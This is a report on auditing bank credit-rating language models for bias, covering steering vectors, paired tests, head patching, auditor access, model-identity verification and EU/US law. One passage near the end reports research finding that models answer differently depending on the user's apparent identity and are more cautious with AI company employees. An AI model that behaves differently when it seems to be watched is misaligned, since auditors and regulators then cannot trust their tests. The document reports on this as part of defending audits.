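Cyberey and colleagues developed a white-box audit for cases like this. It has six steps:

1. Describe who will use the model, what it receives and what it decides.
2. State the requirement. A rating should not depend on gender, for example, while an admission decision should depend on grades.
3. Write test applications, with gender removed or set to "unknown".
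4. Find a steering vector for gender, which is a direction in the model's internal values that stands for the concept.
5. Run each application several times, adding a different amount of that vector each time.
6. Compare the average response with a threshold.

For step 4, they use a separate set of sentences full of gender stereotypes, written by ChatGPT. They score each sentence by how much more probability the model gives to "female" than to "male" after reading it, so nobody has to label the sentences by hand. They then subtract the mean internal vector for neutral sentences from each sentence's vector. Next, they average the vectors of the feminine sentences, weighted by score so that strongly gendered sentences count for more, and subtract the same weighted average for the masculine ones. They do this at every layer and use held-out sentences to choose the best layer and set the length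 of the resulting vector.

Step 5 replaces an application's internal vector h, at the chosen layer, with

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

v is the steering vector, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and h₀ is the average for neutral sentences. The part in brackets removes the gender signal the application already carries, and λv adds a chosen amount, with λ ranging from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Suppose v̂ is (1, 0), v is (2, 0), h₀ is (1, 0) and h is (4, 3). Then ρ is 3, and removing the existing signal gives (1, 3). Setting λ to 0.5 gives (2, 3), and −0.5 gives (0, 3). The second coordinate, which stands for everything else about the applicant, stays at 3 throughout.

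The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the results at 11 values of λ. If the probability of "Bad" is 45% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the score is −5 percentage points. The gap between the two ends is 10 points, so the score isn't on the same scale as the result of a test that compares women with men. The score also misses a model that penalises both ends equally, because the slope is then zero.

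Cyberey and colleagues tried the audit on four simulated tasks, using models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models judged defendants from a transcript of their speech, rated 1,000 applicants from a German credit dataset, decided on university admissions and answered medical exam questions. On admissions and medicine, steering and ordinary input tests both mostly found little bias, so steering doesn't show strong bias in every task. On credit, the two methods' results often disagreed. The table gives the effect of femininity on the probability of a "Bad" rating, in percentage points. A negative number means the model favoured women.

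| Model | Gender word swapped | Steering | Steering, vector from other texts | Most one-sided names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.78 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

An auditor whose only test was swapping the word "female" for "male" would probably have found no bias in Llama. In Fin-Llama3, a version trained further on financial text, the same auditor would have reported a bias against women, although steering and tests with names both indicated a bias in favor of women. For Qwen, steering added nothing to what outside testing had shown.

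### Would a real applicant trigger the change?

Loan applicants can't add a vector to layer 15 of a model, so a steering result needs a link to something they might write. The last column of the table provides one. Cyberey and colleagues left out the gender field and inserted first names from US birth records. The more feminine a name was in those records, the further it moved the model along the steering vector, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.82. For the names most exclusive to one sex, Llama showed a gap between the sexes nearly as large as its steering score.

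Most names had a much weaker effect. When the researchers included every name for which at least 90% of bearers are the same sex, Llama's gap fell from 4.26 points to 1.26. The steering score therefore looks more like a worst case than what a typical applicant would experience.

They also checked whether steering disturbs the rest of the application. The first-order Sobol' index measures the share of the variation in a model's output that one input accounts for by itself:

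Sᵢ = Var(average output for each value of input i) / Var(output)

For Llama, the index for credit history was 0.33. Steering changed the indices of the five most important inputs by at most 0.01 in any model, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. Cyberey and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector isolates gender, but the indices would also barely change if the vector carried a little of the concept "low risk". Steering would then give every applicant roughly the same bonus, and adding a constant to every output doesn't change the indices. Steering with random vectors of the same length, and with vectors for unrelated concepts, would be a better test.

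The courtroom task gives more reason for caution. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, steering towards "Black" gave a sensitivity score of 19.7 points for convictions, but a steering vector derived from different texts gave 4.6. In all four models, steering towards "Black" raised convictions, whereas stating that the defendant was Black lowered them by 6 to 15 points. Changing the defendant's dialect, which only implies race, also lowered convictions slightly in three of the four models.

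Cyberey and colleagues stress that their two steering vectors agree more closely than their two input tests do. That shows the measurement is fairly stable, but it doesn't show that a model would treat any defendant the way the steering results suggest. In three of the models, neither input test confirmed the direction of the steering result. The models may react differently to race when it is stated outright, or the vector may contain something besides race.

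A steering score alone therefore doesn't establish bias, but it is a good reason to look for a stand-in for gender that changes decisions. In the credit task, names had this effect. The score also doesn't identify which attention heads are involved. To find them, an auditor can measure how far each head's output points along the gender vector, then patch the heads that contribute most.

### How much outside testing can find

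A black-box auditor can automate the search for stand-ins. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan results were described earlier, had a language model read 30 sample inputs and suggest traits that might affect decisions. Their system then writes and tests paired applications for each trait. It discards any trait that the tested model's explanations cite as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flips, because the aim is to find influences that the explanations leave out.

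A standard test for gender and race would have missed several biases in how models assessed loan applications. Signs of good English raised approval rates by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points in three models, and a formal tone raised them by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two. Either could stand in for ethnicity. In two applications that differed only in religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

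To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases by instructing a model to favour or penalise a trait without saying so. The method found 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction right every time. In five repeat runs with one model, it found the gender bias every time and the English bias four times. However, it can't find a trait that nobody suggests, and its rewrites sometimes change more than intended. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested traits for this second reason.

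Outside testing can also cover many situations. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 different personas and asked it to make everyday choices, such as whether to phone a nurse about a feverish child. From 804 combinations of an activity and a demographic trait, they collected 506 scenarios where the choices differed significantly between groups. They made up to four attempts to find a difference for each combination, without statistical correction, so chance could have produced up to about 150 of the 506. Most are probably real, but the total doesn't measure how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for differences.

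The different kinds of audit answer different questions:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired applications | Any influence that someone thinks to vary | Untested stand-ins, and the cause inside the model | That the attribute changed decisions on these applications |
| Steering | Sensitivity to a concept, including through stand-ins nobody listed | Concepts that don't lie along one direction, and the words responsible | That the output changes when this internal direction changes |
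| Patching heads | Where the information travels | Effects spread over many components, or hidden by self-repair | That these heads carry part of an effect already observed |

None of these methods can prove that a model is unbiased. If the auditor can use only one, it should be the paired applications, because only they measure what happens to applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Internal access is most valuable when the outside test has found a gap that the bank wants to repair, or when steering suggests a gap that the outside test may have missed.

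### Levels of access

Each level below includes everything in the levels above it.

| The auditor gets | Checks this adds |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Paired applications and accuracy on valid and invalid arguments. No attention checks |
| Output probabilities | The logit difference. Still no attention checks |
| Hosted access, reading only | Attention patterns, head outputs and detectors that use them |
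| Hosted access, with changes and gradients | Ablation, activation and path patching, attribution patching, steering |
| Full weights | Analysis of the heads' matrices, retraining, and repeating the audit without the developer |

Output probabilities are worth asking for even though they don't show what the attention heads do. If being a woman lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, every affected applicant still gets a "Good", and an auditor who sees only ratings will find no effect. The same drop could change the rating of an applicant with weaker finances.

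With hosted access, the model stays on someone else's servers and the auditor sends code to run on it. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a working example for open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). Researchers write an intervention in the NNsight software, and the NDIF service runs it and returns the results. A developer could offer something similar for a closed model. The access agreement should list permission to read the model's internals separately from permission to change them, since an auditor who can only read them can't test whether an attention head affects the output.

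The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box are too vague to specify the access needed for an audit of attention heads. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three corresponding access levels, AL1 to AL3. Its grey-box level covers both output probabilities and internal activations, but only the activations are useful for studying attention heads. An audit contract should therefore list the permitted operations instead of using one of these labels.

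*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that auditors' access to leading models is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The bank can let the auditor use the model's weights if it runs an open-weight model, but not if it rents a closed one, because it doesn't have those weights itself.

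### Running the checks on a working system

Most systems use fast attention code called FlashAttention, which processes the tokens in blocks, keeps running totals and discards each block's scores after using them. Storing all the scores for a long input would take a lot of memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a 16,000-token document produces about 260 billion attention weights, or around 500 gigabytes. A 500-token loan application needs only about half a gigabyte, so an auditor can use slower code that stores the weights and confirm that the ratings stay the same.

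A bank that wants to monitor attention continuously could use the modified version of FlashAttention in *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which saves only the weights above a threshold. Since a token's weights sum to 1, at most 20 of them can exceed 0.05, which keeps the file small. Saving the weights this way slowed each generated token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores. But small weights can matter. With a threshold of 0.05, the record would omit "female" for the nearly idle head described earlier, although that word contributed most to the head's output.

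The amount of computing depends mostly on how many heads the auditor tests. Swapping the gender word in 200 pairs of applications takes 400 runs. Patching each of Llama's 1,024 heads on those pairs takes another 204,800 runs, so auditors use gradients to shortlist heads. The steering audit of 1,000 applicants needs 11,000 runs. Research software adds further delay. Blum and colleagues found that steering a single layer increased the time per token by 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens, another popular tool. That is tolerable for a one-off audit, but model size is a harder problem. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such methods have remained largely incompatible with models of more than ten billion parameters running across several processors.

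#### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers worry that an auditor could leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest hosted access, which would let the auditor run any internal analysis but not copy the weights. A determined auditor could still reconstruct the weights from some internal values, so they also want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Alternatives include secure rooms on the developer's premises, like those nuclear inspectors use, and confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those that bind financial auditors.

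They also suggest letting the auditor develop tests on a mock model and then submit the code to run on the real one. For attention audits, the code would have to repeat the whole search for heads on the real model, because head numbers from the mock model would not identify the equivalent heads there.

The auditor also has to keep the test applications secret, because a developer who sees them can train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the tests and the audit code into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that protects its contents from outsiders. The hardware then signs the results. A prototype ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama-3.1, which shows that the approach works for black-box tests, but head-by-head patching would require much more computation.

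#### Is the audited model the one in use?

These checks don't help applicants if the bank later runs a different model. The basic safeguard is a hash, a short code computed from all the weights that changes if any of them does. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider publishes a hash of its model and records the logits, about a kilobyte per token, so that an auditor can later check randomly chosen answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes secure hardware that computes and signs the hash when the model starts up. A regulator can then confirm which weights and system prompt (the standing instructions) produced a given answer.

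Purely mathematical proofs that a provider is running the audited model would remove the need to trust the hardware, but *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) estimates that they take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. It proposes a method that takes far less, in which the provider commits in advance to a record of the model's internal features and the auditor compares it with the features that the audited model should produce. The method caught every substitute its designers tried on three models of up to nine billion parameters, which is encouraging but not a guarantee. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that relying on outputs alone is weaker still if the provider is trying to disguise the substitution.

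A hash of the weights also doesn't detect a changed system prompt, and it won't match if the bank compresses the model to save money. The auditor should examine the compressed version, record the prompt with the hash, and send some of the paired applications through the live system from ordinary customer accounts. If those ratings differ from the audited copy's by more than normal random variation, something has changed since the audit.

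## What laws, supervisors and published standards require

A bank in the EU, the United States, Canada or the UK can currently meet its legal duties on a credit model without anyone examining the model's internal values. The rules require explanations, test results and paperwork. Some European authorities may demand access to a model's internals, and a July 2026 regulation describes that access in terms that would cover activation patching, but it does not require the authorities to examine the internals.

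### What the EU's AI Act asks of a credit model

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most of the duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds its rating system on another company's language model is normally both provider and deployer of that system, because own use counts as putting it into service. The other company is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model.

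Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover, where applicable, any technical means the system has to explain its output and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The article does not mention weights, activations or any other internal value. A provider could probably comply by listing the factors that most affect ratings and tabulating results for women and men.

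Under Article 14(4)(c), the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". An attention map is such a tool, but high attention doesn't mean high influence. The requirement to interpret output correctly is therefore a good reason for a bank not to show attention maps to its loan officers until someone has tested the maps by intervention.

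The technical documentation comes closest to describing the inside of a model. In the wording of May 2026, before the amendment, point 2(b) of Annex IV required it to cover the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" more plausibly means the main factors in the design, such as income and payment history, than a transformer's weights, because the phrase follows the words about what the system optimises for and nobody can explain billions of weights. A regulator could still read the phrase more strictly.

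Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs, but leaves the choice of measures to the provider. Point 2(g) may matter more to an auditor, because it covers the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts and "all test reports", dated and signed. If a bank patches attention heads as part of its validation and writes a report on the results, the report seems to belong in the file, even if the results are bad.

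Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. A false explanation would not do that, though it could easily sound clear and meaningful. Article 86 sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did.

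The July amendment also removed an obstacle to testing. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment extends this permission to deployers, and to providers of other systems and models. This helps auditors find out which words in real application letters stand in for ethnicity. The bank's basic paired test did not need the change, because gender is not a special category and invented applications require no real person's data.

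### When these duties begin

The amendment delayed the high-risk duties but did not change the Act's general starting date (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission evaluations of general-purpose models (Article 92) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, the general date |
| Transparency and oversight for Annex III uses, including credit | 2 December 2027 |
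| The same duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The two later dates come from *Article 14*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an independent site that tracks the law. Under these dates, an applicant refused credit appears to have had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but the provider does not have to supply the information that would support one until 16 months later. A bank might argue that no system counts as high-risk until the high-risk rules apply. The text allows that reading, and a court may have to settle the question.

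### Who can demand the model

The Act gives rights of access to public authorities, experts appointed by the Commission, and notified bodies, which are organisations a member state has approved to certify products. It gives no such right to an outside auditor hired by the bank.

| Who | What they can demand | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor | Documentation and the training, validation and testing data | Where its tasks require them |
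| Financial supervisor | Source code | Only if necessary, and after tests based on the documents and data have proved insufficient |
| Notified body | The trained model, including relevant parameters | Only if necessary, and after all other reasonable means have failed |
| European Commission | A general-purpose model's weights, and the ability to inspect and change its state as it runs | By formal decision, to check a developer's compliance or investigate systemic risk |

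Article 74 makes a bank's financial supervisor responsible for overseeing the bank's high-risk AI systems, and sets out the powers in the first two rows. Seeing the source code would reveal little about bias, because a transformer's code is much the same whether the model is fair or unfair. The difference lies in the weights, and the article does not specify whether "source code" includes them. A supervisor might argue that it does, but the drafters mention trained models explicitly elsewhere, which suggests that they did not mean to include them here. The supervisor might instead rely on its powers under banking law or general product law.

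Annex VII of the EU AI Act, in its wording of April 2026, let a notified body obtain the trained model as a last resort. That power will rarely help with credit systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes two routes to approval, one internal and one through a notified body, and Article 43 of the Act assigns credit systems to the internal route. The bank therefore checks its own system without involving a notified body, the one kind of certifier with a clear right to the model's weights.

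The Commission has much broader powers, but only over general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what such a request may cover, including model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activation patching involves inspecting and modifying that state, so the Commission could demand all the access that patching requires.

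Several other details of the regulation would suit an audit of attention heads. The Commission may set minimum access speeds, which matters because patching every head takes many runs. It may also order the developer to switch off logging during the tests, which would help keep the test applications secret. The regulation also allows access as extensive as that of the developer's own employees.

The Commission can evaluate a model when the information already gathered is not enough to show whether the developer has met its own obligations, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. A gender gap at one bank would probably not trigger an evaluation on either ground. The case for a systemic risk would be stronger if many lenders used the same model and it treated women worse at all of them.

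Article 75 also gives supervisors an indirect route to information about the underlying general-purpose model. A supervisor that cannot finish its investigation without this information can ask the Commission's AI Office to enforce access to it. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The supervisor would not necessarily receive a model it could run experiments on, and it would have to explain why it needed details of attention heads when nobody has agreed how to use them as evidence.

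### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which long predates language models, entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and citing internal policy or a low score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This comes closer than Article 86 to demanding a faithful explanation, although neither specifies a method for producing one.

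Suppose the bank's model gives a woman a logit difference of −1, and the bank writes that it refused her because of her income. An auditor raises the income figure substantially, and the logit difference becomes −0.8. The auditor then restores the income and deletes a two-year break in employment, and the logit difference becomes 1.5. The bank gave the wrong reason, because the break mattered far more than the income. The break may also be a stand-in for gender, so the accurate reason is a clue to possible discrimination. This test needs only three runs of the model and its output probabilities. Patching could show which heads carry information about the break, but the bank doesn't need to know that to write an accurate letter.

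In September 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular warning lenders that use AI not to tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the circular's status before citing it. The duty to give the real reason comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circular.

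US federal law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so a transformer that reads scans is subject to the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that makers of AI devices describe the model and report its performance in different groups of patients, which they can do without inspecting its attention heads.

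### Canada and the UK

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued a guideline on model risk, E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It sets out principles for managing models, including AI models, throughout their life and in proportion to their risk. The supervisor expects banks to understand and control their models but lets them choose the techniques. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, described banks and insurers as having under a year to prove how their AI makes decisions, which suggests a stricter test than the guideline contains. A study of attention heads could be part of the evidence for a high-risk model, alongside ordinary validation.

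The UK has no general AI statute. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law is "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinates regulation. The committee recommends a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It identified opacity as a source of harm, because it is often unclear why a system produced a result and people may not know that one was involved. The recommendations are not binding, and those in the report's summary do not include inspecting models' internals.

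### What the standards leave open

Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so these standards would largely determine what vague phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" require in practice. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them, and the recitals of the amending regulation cite delays in that work as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. Where no such standard applies, Annex IV requires the provider to describe its own way of meeting the requirement.

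The international standards mostly concern organisations and processes:

- **ISO/IEC 42001** sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and **ISO/IEC 42006** sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify that management. A company can hold a valid certificate and still run a biased model, because the certificate covers the management system.
- **ISO/IEC TR 24027** describes sources and measures of bias, and **ISO/IEC TS 6254** describes approaches to explainability. They give an auditor vocabulary and options more than a pass mark.
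- **IEEE 7003** sets out a process for identifying and addressing algorithmic bias over a system's life.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In 2021 it also proposed four principles of explainable AI. Under one of them, explanation accuracy, an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. An attention map would have to pass the intervention tests described earlier to meet this principle. NIST did not specify how large an effect is enough or how many random controls to run, and both would depend on the system.

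Lan and colleagues write that there is no standardised process for recording, comparing and auditing how researchers run experiments on a model's internals. They suggest some starting points, such as running the method on scrambled labels, reporting negative cases and trying several sets of prompts. They compare their goal to the minimum reporting rules that biologists adopted for gene-expression experiments. Any guidelines should, in their view, state only minimal requirements, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A regulator that made attention audits compulsory today would have to invent the procedure, and no one has yet established that two auditors would identify the same circuit in the same model.

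### Who could do the work

Agreed methods are scarce for AI audits in general, not only for those that inspect attention. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) reports that no standard defines a rigorous audit of a leading model. The article followed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

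Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents and data are not enough and that auditors primarily need access to people. This makes sense for audits of attention heads, because the developer's engineers know which layers lack an ordinary attention pattern, what the standing instructions contain and how the live version differs from the one on the test server. Asking them could save an auditor weeks of work.

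Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. For the bank's model, the team would need at least someone who can run and interpret patching experiments, a statistician, and someone who knows credit and discrimination law. Few people have even two of these skills, and an interpretability expert who doesn't know lending might flag an attention head for carrying income information that the bank can lawfully use.

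Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, criticised Amodei's arrangement for working inside the company as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo objected to Anthropic keeping the right to redact reports, although Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. The European Commission's rules favour more distance between experts and developers. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with the developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect independence but could exclude many of the people who know the models best.

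A model may also answer an auditor differently than it would a customer. Krywko describes work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that leading models behave differently depending on the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI company employees tended to be more cautious. Paired applications offer some protection because the auditor sends both versions under the same apparent identity, but a model that is more cautious with auditors might still show a smaller gap between the two than it would with customers.

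Financial firms already have some of the expertise in-house. Tatsat and Ariye Shater, researchers at the British bank Barclays, argue that studying models' internal mechanisms could help financial firms detect bias and meet regulators' expectations. The trade publication Risk.net published their paper in September 2026. Their paper and the earlier experiments at Discover show that people in finance take these methods seriously. But neither is an independent audit of a model that makes decisions about real customers, and a bank that examines its own model has an interest in the result.

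For now, the most realistic arrangement may be for a bank's own validation team to run the internal experiments on an open-weight model. An outside auditor would choose the test applications, hold some back and rerun a sample of the experiments. The supervisor could then inspect the reports under its existing power to see documentation.

### The bank owes the explanation, but the developer holds the model

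This arrangement fails when the bank rents a closed model. The applicant can demand reasons from the bank, and the supervisor can demand documents, but the bank does not have the model's weights and often cannot rerun the decision.

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot, with Ana Jankov, 2026) describes this gap in EU practice. An AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software and business rules that different companies control. Firms often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant in March, the developer updates the model in June, and the applicant asks for an explanation in September. If the bank has only the application and the output "Bad", it can run the application again, but it will then be explaining the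 updated model's decision rather than the one made in March.

Better records would solve part of this problem. If the bank recorded the model version, the full prompt and the output probabilities, it could at least show what it asked and how close the decision was. To test the same model again, it would also need the developer to keep the old version available. Experiments on the attention heads would also require the developer to let an auditor change the model's internal values.

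People disagree about who should be responsible. Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models* reports that Julian Nyarko, who worked with Ma on the study of racial bias in suggested prices, would hold the companies that deploy models accountable, perhaps by having regulators require them to run bias audits. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, however, thinks developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify risks.

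Both have a point, because they are describing different tasks. The bank should test the model on mortgages, since only the bank knows which products it sells and what its applicants write. But only the developer can open a closed model or preserve an old version. If a law put the whole duty on the bank, the bank would run plenty of paired tests but could explain few of the causes behind the results. A developer with the whole duty would offer general assurances about a model whose behaviour depends on its use.

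Current European incentives discourage developers from sharing documentation. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft Commission guidance on multi-purpose systems, including language models sold through programming interfaces. Under the draft, providers of these systems face the high-risk duties unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. The easiest response for a developer is to prohibit credit scoring in its terms. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts such a system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, and the original developer does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out that use.

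A bank in that position would have to give the applicant an explanation and the supervisor a technical file, but that article would give it no right to the developer's help. Before signing a contract, the bank should get the developer to agree in writing that the model may be used for credit decisions, to keep each version for as long as applicants can challenge decisions, and to let an auditor run agreed experiments on the model. If the developer refuses, the bank can use an open-weight model, which may perform somewhat worse but which the bank can keep, rerun and inspect internally.

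## Making findings agree between auditors and across systems

Two auditors with full access to the same model can attribute a gender gap to different attention heads, each with good evidence. A supervisor reading their reports then has to work out whether one auditor made a mistake or both explanations fit the model.

### Why several circuits fit one behaviour

The two heads discussed earlier both carry the applicant's gender to the last token. If the later layer needs only one of them, a circuit that includes either head reproduces the bank's ratings. An auditor who wants the smallest circuit has to drop one, and the choice may depend only on the order in which the software tests the heads.

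Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They used networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

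In this network, 85 circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND and OR, and kept every set of labels that fitted the neurons' values. Each circuit had about 536 such sets on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They counted a match only if patching changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Passing a patching test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

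When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit would not always leave a single explanation, because several can tie for smallest. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

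These networks have no attention heads and perform only very simple tasks, so the counts don't carry over to a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also consider the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. A bank that only wants to close a gender gap could accept that view. But an auditor who writes that a particular head causes the gap is making a stronger claim, and a colleague might be able to make the same claim about another head.

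### 15,840 analyses of one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far auditors' statements could diverge when GPT-2 Small performed the familiar task of completing a sentence with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, taking every option from a published implementation. With none of these choices fixed, two analyses would disagree 73.2% of the time. The last column below shows how often they would still disagree if everyone made the same choice in that row.

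| Choice | Options | Disagreement left after fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Value that replaces an ablated component | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method of finding the circuit | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts for the interventions | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

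Two of the replacement values don't use the altered prompts, which rules out some combinations and leaves 18,480 planned analyses. One of the seven methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these (52.3%), and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A short program then turned every circuit into a statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. A provider might put this sort of statement in its technical file under the EU's AI Act. Mahale fixed the program and the analysis plan before running the main experiment, so the results could not influence the wording.

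The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributes the behaviour to a distributed set of components in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) attributes it to a sparse set in the late layers. These two differ enough that a supervisor who received one of each might reasonably think the auditors had examined different models.

The circuits themselves had little in common. Mahale measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, and the median pair scored 4%. The overlap was low partly because the circuits differed so much in size. A third had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a small circuit lies entirely inside a large one, their overlap is only 10/10,000, or 0.1%.

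Circuit size also affects the statements, since "sparse" and "distributed" count as a disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1%, a much bigger drop than fixing any single choice in the table produced. But that figure averages very unequal cases. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections cover so much of the model that they all led to the same statement. At each of the smaller sizes, the full statements still differed in 34% to 58% of pairs.

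Circuit size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. When Mahale held size constant, the real circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. Across all sizes, the real circuits look less consistent than random circuits matched to them in size, which disagreed in 67.7% of pairs. This is because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches practically every head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small and always produces the same statement. The search methods are therefore detecting something, but not consistently enough for a regulatory file.

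The 73.2% figure gives every combination of settings equal weight, but auditors would probably cluster around a few popular defaults, so it doesn't predict how often two working auditors would disagree. The surviving analyses also overrepresent one metric, comprehensiveness. It lost only 13 of its 3,960 analyses, while another metric, sufficiency, lost 78%, so comprehensiveness made up 52% of the final set instead of the planned quarter. The experiment also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so by August 2026.

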